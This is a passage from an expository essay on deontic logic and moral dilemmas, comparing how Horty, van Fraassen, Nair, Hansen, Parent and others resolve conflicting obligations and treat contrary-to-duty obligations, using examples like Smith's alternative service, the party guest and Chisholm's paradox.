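On the conflict account, the woman ought to dine with the first twin, because this follows from one of the subsets, and ought to dine with the second, because this follows from the other. She is not obliged to dine with both, since neither subset requires it. On the disjunctive account, she is obliged to do only what both subsets require. She therefore ought to dine with one twin or the other, but is not obliged to dine with either one in particular.

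Replacing "some" with "each" therefore turns the view that she faces a real conflict into Brink and Zimmerman's disjunctive answer. Both accounts keep inheritance. The conflict account gives up agglomeration, because she ought to go to each dinner but has no obligation to go to both. It also gives up deontic consistency, because dining with the second twin means not dining with the first, so she both ought and ought not to dine with the first. The disjunctive account keeps deontic consistency, and it keeps agglomeration because if every subset requires each of two acts, every subset requires both.

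On either account, the conflict does not affect unrelated obligations. The woman who had made opposed promises about Jones also ought to visit Tom and ought not to visit him without giving him a letter. Her obligations have two maximal consistent subsets, one for each promise about Jones. Both contain her obligations about Tom, so on either account she ought to give him the letter.

### Van Fraassen's logic

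Horty's conflict account extends a logic that van Fraassen proposed in 1973. Nair notes that the two are equivalent if one leaves out the part of Horty's system that covers how reasons of different strengths interact. Van Fraassen started with possible outcomes instead of subsets. He defined each outcome's score as the set of commands it fulfils. An act is obligatory if it occurs in some outcome whose score is not included in the score of any outcome without it.

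The woman with two dinners faces three possible outcomes. If she dines with either twin, the score contains only her promise to that twin. If she stays at home, the score is empty. Dining with the first twin is obligatory because no other outcome fulfils her promise to him, and dining with the second is obligatory for the same reason. Staying at home is not obligatory, because its empty score is included in the other two.

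Van Fraassen's scores do not measure how important the commands are. Given one command to have lunch and another to save a drowning child, the same comparison would make both acts obligatory. Horty's priority ordering removes the command to have lunch before the comparison begins.

### Smith's alternative service

One might ask why anyone needs subsets or scores, since Williams avoided the contradiction by simply rejecting agglomeration. The standard reply is the argument about the citizen who must fight or perform public service, whom logicians usually call Smith:

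1. Smith ought to fight or do alternative service. (This is the law.)
2. Smith ought not to fight. (This is his religion.)
3. Therefore, Smith ought to do alternative service.

The conclusion seems plainly right, but it does not follow from either premise alone. Someone could obey the law by fighting, or avoid fighting by staying at home. To get the conclusion, we have to combine the premises into a single obligation both to fight or serve and not to fight. If agglomeration never holds, we cannot combine them, and Smith has no reason to report for service.

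Nair and Horty give a similar example about money. A man with only $15 has promised to lend $5 to a friend tomorrow and to give $5 to charity. If he had made only one of these promises, he could keep it and still afford a $7 film. He can't keep both and see the film, so it seems he ought not to go. Ordinary budgeting depends on combining obligations in this way.

Smith's case also poses a difficulty for van Fraassen's idea that every obligation comes from some particular command or value. Neither the law nor Smith's religion commands him to do alternative service. He could comply with the law by fighting, and his religion may have no rule about public service. He ought to do it because of the two commands together. Van Fraassen's logic still gives the right result, because Smith can fulfil both commands by serving without fighting, and he cannot fulfil both without serving.

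A rule that combines two obligations whenever the agent can fulfil both gives the right answers for Smith and for the man with $15, but Nair and Horty show that together with inheritance it still leads to explosion. Suppose someone ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. By inheritance, she ought to meet Sam for a drink or throw him into a canal. She can fulfil this obligation and also her obligation not to meet him, so the rule combines them, and it follows that she ought to throw Sam into a canal.

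Opponents of dilemmas face this problem too. They may deny that anyone ever ought, all things considered, both to meet Sam and not to meet him. But they can hardly deny that someone might have a reason to meet him, such as a promise to Sam, and a reason not to, such as a promise to Melissa. If reasons obey the same two principles, this person has a reason to throw Sam into a canal. Anyone who accepts Ross's prima facie duties therefore needs an account of how to reason with conflicting ones, even if only one of them can determine what the person ought to do, all things considered.

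Horty's system avoids the conclusion that the agent ought to throw Sam into a canal because it forms the subsets only from the original binding oughts. "Meet Sam or throw him into a canal" is only a consequence of one of these oughts, so it cannot be included in a subset. In Smith's case, by contrast, the law creates the obligation to fight or serve, so that obligation can be combined in a subset with the religious obligation not to fight. Together they imply that Smith ought to perform alternative service.

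Nair adds that Smith comes from a family with a strong military tradition, so he also ought to fight, out of duty to his family. If this duty and his religious duty are not ranked against each other, the conflict and disjunctive accounts differ about Smith as well as about the twins.

| Case | Binding oughts | Maximal consistent subsets | Conflict account | Disjunctive account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
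| Lunch and drowning child | Rescue the child | One: rescue | He ought to rescue the child. | He ought to rescue the child. |
| Two dinners | Dine with the first twin; dine with the second twin | Two: the first dinner; the second dinner | She ought to dine with the first, and she ought to dine with the second. | She ought to dine with one or the other. |
| Smith | Fight or serve; do not fight | One, containing both | He ought to serve. | He ought to serve. |
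| Smith with a military family | Fight or serve; do not fight; fight | Two: fight or serve, and do not fight; fight or serve, and fight | He ought to serve, and he ought to fight. | He ought to fight or serve. |

In the last case, the disjunctive account leaves Smith with the choice the law originally gave him. This seems a sensible answer for a man who has to decide, provided his duties to his family and his religion balance. But the account no longer supports the conclusion that he ought to serve. Nair thinks Smith may still draw that conclusion, because serving is part of one of his two plans.

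### Nair's criticism

Horty's system gives the right answer about Smith if we know where his obligations come from. Nair points out that people often know what they ought to do without knowing why, and that the argument about Smith seems just as good to them. He argues that no logic can explain this without also allowing explosion.

By a logic, Nair means an account of which premises guarantee the truth of which conclusions. Any such account has two properties:

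- Monotonicity: adding premises never removes a conclusion. If some premises guarantee that a conclusion is true, they still guarantee it when we learn more.
- Cut: a conclusion can serve as a premise. If the original premises guarantee an intermediate conclusion, and the two together guarantee a final one, the original premises alone guarantee the final one.

Suppose a logic accepts both Smith's argument and the inference from "he ought to fight" to "he ought to fight or do alternative service". Suppose also that a different man ought to fight because of his family and ought not to fight because of his religion, and that his country has no law about service. Since he ought to fight, he ought to fight or do alternative service, and by monotonicity this still holds when we add his obligation not to fight. By cut, we can use this result as a premise in Smith's argument, and it follows that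 he ought to do alternative service. We could replace "do alternative service" with anything else, so everything is obligatory.

The same man shows that, in Horty's system, the premises of Smith's argument do not guarantee its conclusion if we look only at oughts and ignore their sources. On the conflict account, he ought to fight or serve and he ought not to fight, but it is false that he ought to serve. The argument works for Smith only because the law is a separate source of the obligation to fight or serve, and we cannot tell from the wording of that obligation whether it has a separate source.

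Nair's own solution is to distinguish good reasoning from reasoning that logically guarantees its conclusion. People reason well when they accept a reliable witness's testimony, although the witness might be wrong. Similarly, he thinks, people reason well about obligations if they treat each premise as though there were an independent good reason to do what it requires. Someone who starts from the premises that Smith ought to fight or serve and that he ought not to fight may therefore combine them to conclude that he ought to serve. But people may not treat their conclusions this way, so someone who has only inferred "he ought to fight or serve" from "he ought to fight" may not combine it with "he ought not to fight". This restriction blocks explosion by giving up cut.

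Nair also develops a version that gives up monotonicity, so that learning something new can force a person to withdraw a conclusion. In the case of Smith's military family, Smith can no longer conclude under this version that he ought to serve. His obligation to fight already implies that he ought to fight or serve, so the law no longer counts as a separate reason. Nair regards this as a mistake and prefers to give up cut instead.

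Giving up cut has an odd consequence. Suppose the man whose country has no law about service works out that he ought to fight or serve and writes this in a notebook. A year later he has forgotten how he reached it and treats it as a premise. He may now conclude that he ought to do alternative service, though he could not have done so when he wrote it down. Nair can reply that the man's reasoning is sensible given what he remembers, just as it is sensible to believe a witness who turns out to be mistaken. In a 2005 passage that Nair quotes, the logician Lou Goble raised a different worry, that solutions of this kind offer only a "weaker substitute" for the validity of Smith's argument. Nair answers that we are sure that Smith reasons well, not that his premises guarantee his conclusion.

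This answer is persuasive about Smith, but Nair admits that he has not fully explained why people are justified in treating their premises as independent reasons. If he is right, logicians no longer need one logic that accepts every good argument about obligations, and the weaker logics of the 1970s may be good enough.

### When neither obligation ranks higher

A ranking removes a conflict only if one obligation is strictly more important than the other. One could guarantee this by requiring a strict ranking of every pair of obligations, but Nair and Horty argue against doing so because some obligations may be equally important, like the promises to the twins. Others may be impossible to compare, as the obligations of Sartre's student seem to be.

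A small change to each case shows how they differ. If the woman had also told the first twin that she would bring him a book he needs that evening, that would break the tie. But if the student's mother were slightly lonelier, he would probably be no closer to knowing what to do. Horty's ordering leaves the two oughts unranked in both cases, so it does not show which kind of case the agent is in.

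Whether an unranked pair is a genuine dilemma depends partly on when a reason creates an obligation. Nair and Horty describe two common views. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm held that an agent ought to do something if there is an undefeated reason to do it. Others hold that the reasons for the act must outweigh the reasons against it. These views usually agree when one reason is stronger. In a tie, each dinner has an undefeated reason in its favour, but neither reason outweighs the other. On Chisholm's view, the woman ought to go to each dinner. On the other view, she is not obliged to go to either one in particular, though she may still be obliged to choose one. Ross seems closer to the second view, since he says an agent's actual duty is the one more pressing than any other.

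Logic does not settle the choice between the conflict account and the disjunctive account, because the two are equally coherent. Goble (2009), in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*, observes that conflicts seem commonplace, yet standard deontic logic makes them impossible. It does so by assuming principles such as deontic consistency. Van Fraassen's logic and Horty's conflict account both do without that principle, and neither makes everything obligatory. Someone who thinks that the woman with two dinners faces no dilemma therefore needs a moral argument, for example that it would be unfair to say she does wrong whatever she does.

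Simply adding a ranking does not settle the matter, because a ranking is only as good as the reasons for adopting it. Suppose we rank the woman's promises to the twins alphabetically by the twins' names. In Horty's system, one promise would then defeat the other, and she would have only one binding ought. But nobody would think she owed the second twin any less because of his name.

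## Where the rankings come from and when they mislead

People rank obligations by how important, specific or recent they are, and by the authority of whoever imposed them. Judging importance means considering what is at stake, as Ross does when he compares a trivial promise with an accident. For the other three, it is usually enough to know what the rules require, when they took effect and who issued them. This makes them convenient for courts and programmers, but they can favour the wrong obligation.

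### The legal maxims

Lawyers have a Latin maxim for each of these more formal grounds:

- Lex specialis: a specific rule prevails over a general one.
- Lex posterior: a later rule prevails over an earlier one.
- Lex superior: a rule from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority.

Joyce's (2020) master's dissertation on software agents, *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, illustrates lex specialis with two rules of etiquette taken from Horty. One forbids eating with the fingers, and the other requires it when the dish is asparagus. We don't know who made these rules or when, so we can't rank them by authority or recency. But the asparagus rule clearly prevails when someone serves asparagus, because it is more specific.

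The maxims can conflict. Suppose a town council passed a by-law allowing ice-cream vans to park beside the lake in the town park, and this year it bans all vehicles from the park. The vans may stay if the more specific rule takes priority, but not if the more recent one does. Lawyers have a traditional maxim for this case too, that a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one. This is often sensible, because councillors who vote for a general ban may not be thinking about ice-cream vans. But if the council passed the ban because an ice-cream van had hit a child, it clearly meant the ban to cover ice-cream vans.

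Each maxim depends on an assumption about where the rules come from. Recency matters when the same source issued both rules and can revise them. It does not rank promises made to different people, since Abel's later promise to Charlie does not cancel his earlier one to Baker. Specificity matters when the author of the specific rule had such cases in mind. Authority matters when both sources belong to one accepted hierarchy, as a parliament and a town council do. Antigone and Creon share no such hierarchy, because she holds that the laws of the gods outrank his decree and he disagrees.

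### General and specific instructions

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, try to derive the maxims from more basic principles. They designed their calculus, a set of rules for drawing conclusions, for software that keeps track of what a person wants as the person gives new instructions. Their example is a sister who gives instructions about cooking. The calculus applies inheritance, the principle behind the speed-limit inference, to acts that are obligatory, forbidden or optional:

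- If she says that an act is obligatory, more general acts are obligatory as well. Someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection.
- If she says that an act is forbidden, more specific acts are forbidden as well. Someone who may not cook vegetables may not cook peppers.
- If she says that an act is optional, more specific acts are not obligatory and more general acts are not forbidden.

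These inferences are defeasible, meaning a later statement can block them. Suppose the sister says, "You must help cook vegetables on Monday", and later says, "You cannot cook vegetables in the morning." The second statement forbids cooking vegetables on Monday morning, which includes helping to cook them. The first statement would have made cooking vegetables obligatory, but because the second contradicts this, it blocks every conclusion from the first about Monday morning.

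| First statement | Later statement | Result where both apply |
|---|---|---|
| You must help cook vegetables. | You cannot cook vegetables. | Helping to cook vegetables is forbidden. |
| You cannot cook vegetables. | You must help cook vegetables. | Helping to cook vegetables is obligatory, but cooking peppers is still forbidden. |
| You must help cook. | Cooking is optional. | Helping to cook is no longer obligatory. |
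| You must cook. | You cannot cook vegetables. | Cooking vegetables is forbidden, but cooking something else satisfies both instructions. |

Olson and colleagues prove general versions of all four results. When two instructions really conflict, the later one prevails, so lex posterior follows from the calculus. A later specific instruction only makes an exception to an earlier general one. But a later general instruction completely displaces an earlier specific obligation, which is the opposite of what the lawyers' maxim about special laws recommends. A sister who has just said not to cook vegetables probably remembers what she said before, but a council may have forgotten an old by-law.

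The last row of the table illustrates Olson and colleagues' main claim about specificity. An obligation to cook is not an obligation to cook vegetables, so it does not conflict with the ban on cooking vegetables, even though the ban seems to prevail because it is more specific. The ban would prevail in either order. Olson and colleagues therefore call lex specialis a "red herring", but they add that this depends on accepting inheritance, which some logicians reject.

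Their proofs about specificity concern acts, not circumstances. In the asparagus example, both rules are about eating with the fingers, but one applies in narrower circumstances. The calculus treats this as a direct conflict and settles it by recency. If a host mentions the asparagus rule first and the general rule later, guests may not eat asparagus with their fingers. If both rules date from the same moment, as in a book of etiquette, each blocks the other's conclusion, so neither follows. Readers of the book would still know what to do, so specificity seems to matter, at least for circumstances. The calculus does not yield lex superior either, because it covers the instructions of only one person or institution at a time.

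A specific rule can also be a bad one. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) gives an example in which one ought not to kill a dog called Fido, but ought to kill him if he is attacking a child. Its method compares obligations in pairs and writes the condition of the more specific one into the other as an exception, so the ban on killing Fido does not apply during an attack. That is the right answer, but only because a child's life is at stake. The same method would give priority to a rule that required killing Fido if he barked at night, because that rule is just as specific.

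### The party guest

Even when everyone agrees on a ranking, people can apply it in different ways. Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, gives an example known as the order puzzle. Before a party, a guest receives three instructions, listed here from most to least important:

1. The guest's mother says: if you drink anything, don't drive.
2. The guest's best friend says: if you go to the party, do the driving.
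3. An acquaintance says: if you go to the party, have a drink with me.

The guest goes to the party. Hansen thinks it is clear that the guest should drive and refuse the drink, but it is surprisingly hard to find a procedure that gives this answer.

One simple procedure starts from the facts and repeatedly adopts the highest-ranked instruction that applies and is compatible with those already adopted. When the guest goes to the party, the friend's and the acquaintance's instructions apply. The mother's does not, because the guest has not yet drunk anything. The friend ranks above the acquaintance, so the guest ought to drive. Having a drink is compatible with driving, so the guest ought to do that too. The mother's instruction now applies, but it contradicts the obligation to drive, so the procedure skips it. The guest therefore ends up drinking and driving, against the highest-ranked instruction.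 The procedure is easy to use, and it may be the best one available to someone who learns of each instruction only when it applies, but this guest knew all three before leaving home.

*Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic* (Parent, 2011) sets out the revised version of Horty's system that he published in 2007. In it, adopting one instruction can trigger another, which can then defeat a third that seemed binding. The acquaintance's request triggers the mother's instruction, which defeats the friend's, so the guest ought to have the drink and not drive. This respects the mother's instruction, and it would be the right advice for someone who had already had a drink. But the friend loses a driver because of a request that matters less than the friend's own.

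Hansen's solution, as Parent describes it, goes down the ranking from the top, including instructions that don't apply yet. It keeps each instruction that the guest can obey together with those already kept. A guest who never drinks cannot disobey the mother's instruction, so the guest can obey both her and the friend by driving and staying sober. The guest could not also obey the acquaintance, so the procedure drops that request. This is the answer Hansen wanted, and it sacrifices only the least important instruction.

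The guest can obey any two of the instructions but not all three, so comparing them two at a time would not reveal the problem. The acquaintance's request does not conflict with the mother's instruction alone or with the friend's alone, so no higher-ranked instruction seems to rule it out.

### When a third norm changes the answer

Parent argues that Horty's approach can also go wrong in medicine. Chemotherapy works best on schedule, but it can reduce a patient's white blood cells so far that an infection could be fatal. Suppose a patient's count is low. The doctor has three obligations, again from most to least important:

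1. If the doctor gives the next dose on schedule, the doctor ought to give a drug that keeps the white cell count safe.
2. The doctor ought to give the next dose on schedule.
3. The doctor ought to postpone the dose.

If the patient can take the drug, the doctor should give both the dose and the drug. If the patient is allergic to the drug, then on Horty's approach the rule about it no longer counts, because nobody can follow it. Giving the dose on schedule then outranks postponing it, so the doctor ought to give the dose without the drug. Parent thinks the doctor should postpone the dose, since giving it would violate the most important of the three obligations. If another dose would certainly kill the patient, any doctor would stop the treatment.

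Parent suggests that the mistake comes from treating obligations like beliefs. Students are usually adults, and adults usually have jobs. A student who has no job may still be an adult, because she may be an exception to the rule about jobs. We can reasonably set a rule of thumb aside when the facts contradict it. But the patient's allergy is a reason not to give the dose, and it does not make the dose an exception to the rule about the drug.

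This contrast between beliefs and obligations does not always hold. Hansen describes someone who remembers from physics that lightning cannot strike people in cars. A coroner reports that lightning struck a certain man, and a neighbour says that he must have been drinking and driving. The person would naturally conclude that the man wasn't in a car and the neighbour is wrong. The lightning strike counts against the rule's condition, being in a car, because the person takes the physical rule to have no exceptions. Whether a rule allows exceptions may therefore matter more than whether it concerns belief or action.

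Horty suggested that one could reply by rewriting "if you give the dose, give the drug" as an unconditional obligation to make true the statement "either you do not give the dose or you give the drug". On his approach, the doctor then ought to postpone. But Parent, borrowing an example from Hansen, objects that rewriting rules in this way has strange results elsewhere. Suppose someone ought to wear a raincoat if it rains and their best suit if it does not, but the suit is at the laundry. If both rules are rewritten, they ought to wear the raincoat whatever the weather, because both statements can be true only if it rains and they wear the raincoat.

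Parent's own method starts with the largest sets of norms whose demands are compatible with each other and with the facts. It discards any set that demands only part of what another set demands, then uses the ranking to choose among the rest. The discarding step addresses the case of a man who ought to go to a birthday party and, if he goes, has a stronger obligation to tell the hosts in advance, but has no way of telling them. Hansen's method keeps the stronger obligation and drops the obligation to go, which Parent finds counterintuitive. The set containing only "tell the hosts if you go" demands nothing of someone who stays at home, so Parent discards it and concludes that the man ought to go.

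The same step causes trouble with the three instructions about drinking and driving. The mother's and the friend's instructions together require only that the guest drive, because the guest has not drunk anything. The friend's and the acquaintance's together require the guest to drive and to drink. Parent's method therefore discards the first set, which is the one Hansen wanted. The best remaining set contains the mother's and the acquaintance's instructions, so the guest ought to drink and not drive.

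| Case | Horty's 2007 version | Hansen's method | Parent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three instructions about a party | Drink and do not drive | Drive and do not drink | Drink and do not drive |
| Chemotherapy without the drug | Give the dose on schedule | Postpone the dose | Postpone the dose |
| Birthday without telling the hosts | Go | No obligation to go | Go |

Hansen's method seems to do best on these cases. Its answer about the birthday is debatable but not absurd, since the hosts need to know how many people are coming and the obligation to tell them is the stronger one. Parent's answer is also less stable than it looks. If the man is tired, and so has a slight reason to stay at home, his case has the same structure as the chemotherapy case, and under Parent's method he should stay at home. It is odd for such a weak reason to reverse the answer when he already had a strong obligation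 not to arrive unannounced.

### Exceptions and violations

Horty's approach goes wrong in the chemotherapy case because it treats an obligation the doctor cannot meet as if it had an exception. Piazza and Sabatini discuss an example that shows the difference between exceptions and violations. Under the rules of a certain place, a house ought not to have a fence. If it has one anyway, the fence ought to be white. Anyone who has a dog ought to have a white fence.

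Suppose two neighbours have identical white fences, but only one has a dog. The dog owner has done nothing wrong, because a dog owner's obligation to have a fence overrides the ban on fences. The other neighbour has violated the ban, though an inspector could not tell this from the fences alone. That neighbour fulfilled a contrary-to-duty obligation by painting the fence white, which was the best thing to do once it was there, but this did not undo the violation.

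In Piazza and Sabatini's logic, each rule comes with a list of conditions that must hold for it to apply and exceptions that must not. The ban on fences has an exception for having a dog. Having a fence is not listed as an exception, so building one does not lift the ban. If every fact that clashed with a rule counted as an exception, nobody could violate a rule, because doing what it forbids would lift the prohibition.

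This matters for penalties. In another of their examples, drivers ought not to double-park, and anyone who double-parks when they ought not to has to pay a fine. The fine depends on both the double-parking and the prohibition. If the rules exempted ambulances, an ambulance driver who double-parked would owe nothing. An ordinary driver who double-parked would owe the fine, but only if the prohibition still holds after the car is parked.

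An agent deciding what to do next must take past violations as given. Piazza and Sabatini describe a manager who ought to review a budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval, and if she doesn't, she ought not to. Once she has failed to review it, she therefore ought not to submit it. The obligation to review it no longer helps her decide whether to submit it, but it is still the reason her failure to review it was wrong.

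Defeated obligations need separate treatment because violating one does not necessarily mean doing wrong. Hansen calls a conditional instruction violated whenever its condition is true and its demand is not met. By this definition, the sober guest who drives home has violated the acquaintance's request. The definition is useful for recording which instructions the guest followed, but it doesn't show that the guest did anything wrong, because more important instructions ruled out the drink. The same is true of the man who misses lunch to save a drowning child.

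An obligation that nothing defeats but the agent does not meet is harder to classify. Suppose the woman who promised dinner to each of two twins dines with one of them. On Horty's conflict account, she violates an obligation to the other twin, but on the disjunctive account she violates none. The facts and the ranking are the same on both accounts, so one can't classify her conduct without first deciding whether she is in a genuine dilemma.

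Even if "ought" implies "can", an agent may violate a conditional obligation by failing to do something they can no longer do. Suppose a man borrows money on Monday, knowing that he has to repay it on Friday and will have nothing to repay it with. By Friday he cannot repay it, but he could have complied with "if you borrow money, repay it on time" by not borrowing. Similarly, the doctor can comply with the rule about the drug by postponing the dose. Before treating someone's inability as an exception, one should therefore ask whether they could have avoided the situation in which the rule applied.

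### Comparing sets of rules

Some methods choose an entire set of rules before an agent begins to act. Joyce's example is Andy, a shop worker who must answer the phone immediately and must also attend to customers at the till between ten and eleven. If the phone rings while he is serving someone, he can't do both. Joyce represents each rule as a point and joins two points with a line if the rules can conflict. The method then has four steps:

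1. Colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour.
2. Score each colour by counting how many conflicts its rules win under the chosen ranking.
3. Adopt the rules with the highest-scoring colour.
4. Add any other rule that has no line to a rule already adopted.

No two of the adopted rules conflict, because no line joins two points of the same colour. Joyce proves this for any ranking and any way of colouring the points, so users can rank the rules by authority, recency, specificity or anything else. (The printed formula for recency actually favours the older rule, and the one for specificity favours the more general rule, but both are easy to reverse.) Another version keeps some of the losing rules in a weaker form. For example, if serving customers ranks higher than answering the phone, Andy must still answer the phone except while he is serving someone.

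The proof covers only conflicts between two rules. In the party guest case, one could draw a line between the mother's and the friend's instructions, because they conflict if the guest drinks. But the acquaintance's request does not conflict with either one alone, so it has no line, and step 4 adds the request. The method can therefore never yield the result that the guest should refuse the drink.

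Counting victories can also give too much weight to small matters, because a set of rules that wins three trivial conflicts scores higher than a set that wins one serious conflict. Parent's way of comparing sets avoids this. Suppose a company asks its employee Brown to visit London, Paris and Amsterdam, in that order of importance. He has time for only two trips and cannot combine London with Paris, so he can visit either London and Amsterdam or Paris and Amsterdam. Amsterdam is in both sets, so Parent compares only London with Paris and concludes that Brown should go to London and Amsterdam.

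Parent rejects a stricter test, on which one set is at least as good as another only if each of its members ranks at least as high as every member of the other. Amsterdam ranks below both London and Paris, so neither London and Amsterdam nor Paris and Amsterdam passes this test against the other. Brown could then go to Paris and Amsterdam, even though London matters more than Paris. The two sets seem incomparable here only because of the test.

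But under Parent's comparison, a set of obligations wins if it contains one that outranks everything in the other set, however many lesser obligations the other contains. This gives the wrong answer about Max, for whom the inconvenience of going to a wedding outweighs seeing either of his aunts alone but does not outweigh seeing both. A ranking of single obligations does not determine whether several lesser ones can together outweigh a greater one, which is a question about what matters.

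### Obligations that nobody has ranked

When two obligations are unranked, these methods can still describe the conflict. Parent's method gives the disjunctive answer. Piazza and Sabatini discuss Euthyphro, a character in Plato who is prosecuting his own father for murder, although people think it impious to dishonour a parent. In their logic, one can prove that Euthyphro ought to prosecute his father and, separately, that he ought not to dishonour him, but not that he ought to do both. This fits the claim that he is in a dilemma, but it doesn't help him decide whether to prosecute.

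The usual grounds for ranking obligations are no more help to Sartre's student. Neither his duty to his mother nor his duty to his country is a more specific version of the other. The war is more recent than his relationship with his mother, but this does not make it more important. No authority he accepts has ranked family and country. He could compare how much each duty matters, but he has already been trying to do that.

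A programmer could make software give Euthyphro an answer by adding a rule that justice for a murder victim comes before loyalty to a parent. The opposite rule would be just as easy to add, and the software would apply it equally well. To choose between them, the programmer would have to decide whether Euthyphro should prosecute his father.

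## Does causing the conflict change what the agent ought to do?

A ranking of obligations does not reflect how they came to conflict. Abel promised loans to Baker and Charlie when he knew he could afford only one. Another man might make the same promises in good faith and then lose the money when his bank fails. If the promises are equally important, no ranking will distinguish the two men. Yet Abel caused his own conflict, and it is natural to think that this must affect what he ought to do.

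Donagan, following the usual reading of Aquinas, thought that a fault like Abel's could leave him with no innocent option. Some critics of "ought implies can" hold that people remain bound by their obligations even if they have made themselves unable to fulfil them. Others think Abel's fault is a reason to blame him, but that morality must still guide what he does now.

### Guidance for people who have done wrong

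Thomas Hill objected to Donagan's tolerance of self-caused dilemmas. He says, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that human beings are often guilty, but morality still calls on them "to decide conscientiously and to act rightly from that point on". McConnell, who wrote the entry, adds that wrongdoing is very common, so a theory without definite instructions for wrongdoers would have limited practical value.

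For example, a drunk driver who has hit a cyclist needs to know whether to stop. He ought not to have been driving, but that no longer helps him decide what to do. Donagan could agree that the driver ought to stop and call an ambulance, since doing so breaks no further rule. Donagan and Hill disagree only about cases like Abel's, where every option seems to break a rule.

Even there, someone who thinks Abel will do wrong whatever he does can advise him to make one loan rather than neither, and to tell the other man early enough for him to look for money elsewhere. Gratian would have called this choosing the lesser evil. So the need for guidance doesn't by itself show that Abel has an innocent option. Hill's demand that a person be able to act rightly from now on is stronger, because it requires at least one option to be right. His reason is that people, including the guilty, deliberate in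 order to find a right option.

Abel's fault can still change what he ought to do. One of Ross's basic duties is to repair the wrongs one has done, and only Abel has this duty, because the man whose bank failed did nothing wrong. Suppose each man could pay for the second loan by selling his car. It seems much clearer that Abel ought to sell his than that the other man ought to. This difference doesn't require a dilemma, only that Abel has an obligation he would not have had if he had behaved better.

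### Chisholm's four sentences

Abel's duty of repair is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because another obligation has been or will be violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives examples such as the duty to apologise to a friend one has hurt, or to pay a fine for returning library books late. In 1963, Roderick Chisholm used four sentences about a man called Jones, whose neighbours need help, to show that such obligations are surprisingly hard to express in deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives the most natural translation of these sentences into symbols, where g means that Jones goes and t means that he tells his neighbours he is coming.

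| Sentence | In symbols |
|---|---|
| 1. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours. | Og |
| 2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(g → t) |
| 3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬g → O¬t |
| 4. He does not go. | ¬g |

The third sentence states the contrary-to-duty obligation. All four could easily be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. But standard deontic logic, which includes deontic consistency, inheritance and agglomeration, turns them into a contradiction:

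- From sentences 1 and 2, it follows that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming (Ot).
- From sentences 3 and 4, it follows that he ought not to tell them (O¬t).
- Deontic consistency rules out having both.

In the translation, O comes before the whole conditional in sentence 2 but only before the second half in sentence 3. Putting O in the same place in both removes the contradiction, but then one of the sentences follows from another. If sentence 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from sentence 4 alone, because in standard logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1 alone by inheritance. But so does O(¬g → t), which would require Jones to tell his neighbours he is coming if he stays at home, so the new sentence 3 gives no guidance on what he should do if he doesn't go.

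In *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, Hansen traces this problem to the logician Arthur Prior. Prior pointed out in 1954 that, in an early system of deontic logic, if stealing is forbidden, then stealing commits the thief to doing anything, including adultery. Real contrary-to-duty obligations require only particular acts. A thief ought to return what he stole, and if he keeps it, he does a second wrong.

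Some defenders of dilemmas already reject deontic consistency, so they might hope to accept both conclusions about Jones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this puts a dilemma into a story that doesn't contain one. Once Jones is staying at home, he plainly ought not to say that he is coming. Accepting both conclusions would also imply, by the rest of standard deontic logic, that every act is both obligatory and forbidden. Chisholm's sentences therefore suggest that the logic misrepresents conditional obligations, and they don't support the idea that wrongdoers face dilemmas.

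### When each obligation holds

Adding dates to the obligations solves the problem in many cases. In the encyclopedia's main example, someone promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and the two always meet on Saturdays. The promiser will owe an apology on Saturday if they break the promise, but not otherwise.

On Monday, the promiser ought to help on Friday and ought not to apologise on Saturday. On Friday, once it is too late to help, the promiser ought to apologise on Saturday. These two obligations about the apology are opposed, but they never hold at the same time. This answer relies on the rule that a conditional obligation produces an actual one only when its condition is settled, either because it is in the past or because nobody can now prevent it. On Monday, the promiser can still avoid breaking the promise, even if they will in fact break it, so they do not yet have an obligation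 to apologise. *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (Loewer and Belzer 1983) also uses tense and a distinction between conditional and actual obligations. Its version of Chisholm's example is about Arabella, who ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother.

Dating obligations also prevents what logicians call the pragmatic oddity. If the obligation to help on Friday remained in force after the promiser had broken it, then by agglomeration the promiser would have a single obligation both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it. On the dated account, the first obligation has ended by the time the second begins, so they do not combine. People who think the first obligation continues need to restrict agglomeration instead, as many defenders of dilemmas do for other reasons.

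On the dated account, what Abel ought to do depends on the time. Before he promised anything, he ought not to have made both promises. After promising Baker, he ought not to have promised Charlie. Now that he has promised both, he ought to do the best he still can, which probably means making one loan, warning the other man and compensating him. This satisfies Hill and McConnell and explains why Abel is guilty.

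But dates do not completely resolve Abel's conflict. The promiser can no longer help on Friday once Friday has passed, whereas Abel can still make either loan, so "ought implies can" doesn't end either obligation. To conclude that Abel is obliged only to make one loan or the other, we also need the disjunctive answer.

Other contrary-to-duty obligations apply at the same time as the obligations whose violation triggers them. The encyclopedia describes a cottage whose rules prohibit dogs. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, but if there is a dog, there ought to be one. When someone keeps a dog there, the ban on the dog and the requirement to put up a sign hold at the same time, so attaching dates to the two obligations doesn't separate them.

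The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, the cottage ought to have neither a dog nor a sign, but given that the dog is staying, the owner actually ought to put up the sign. The original obligation remains as an ideal one. The encyclopedia gives two objections. "Ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. If both should, the owner again has incompatible instructions about the sign.

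### Can people escape an obligation by disabling themselves?

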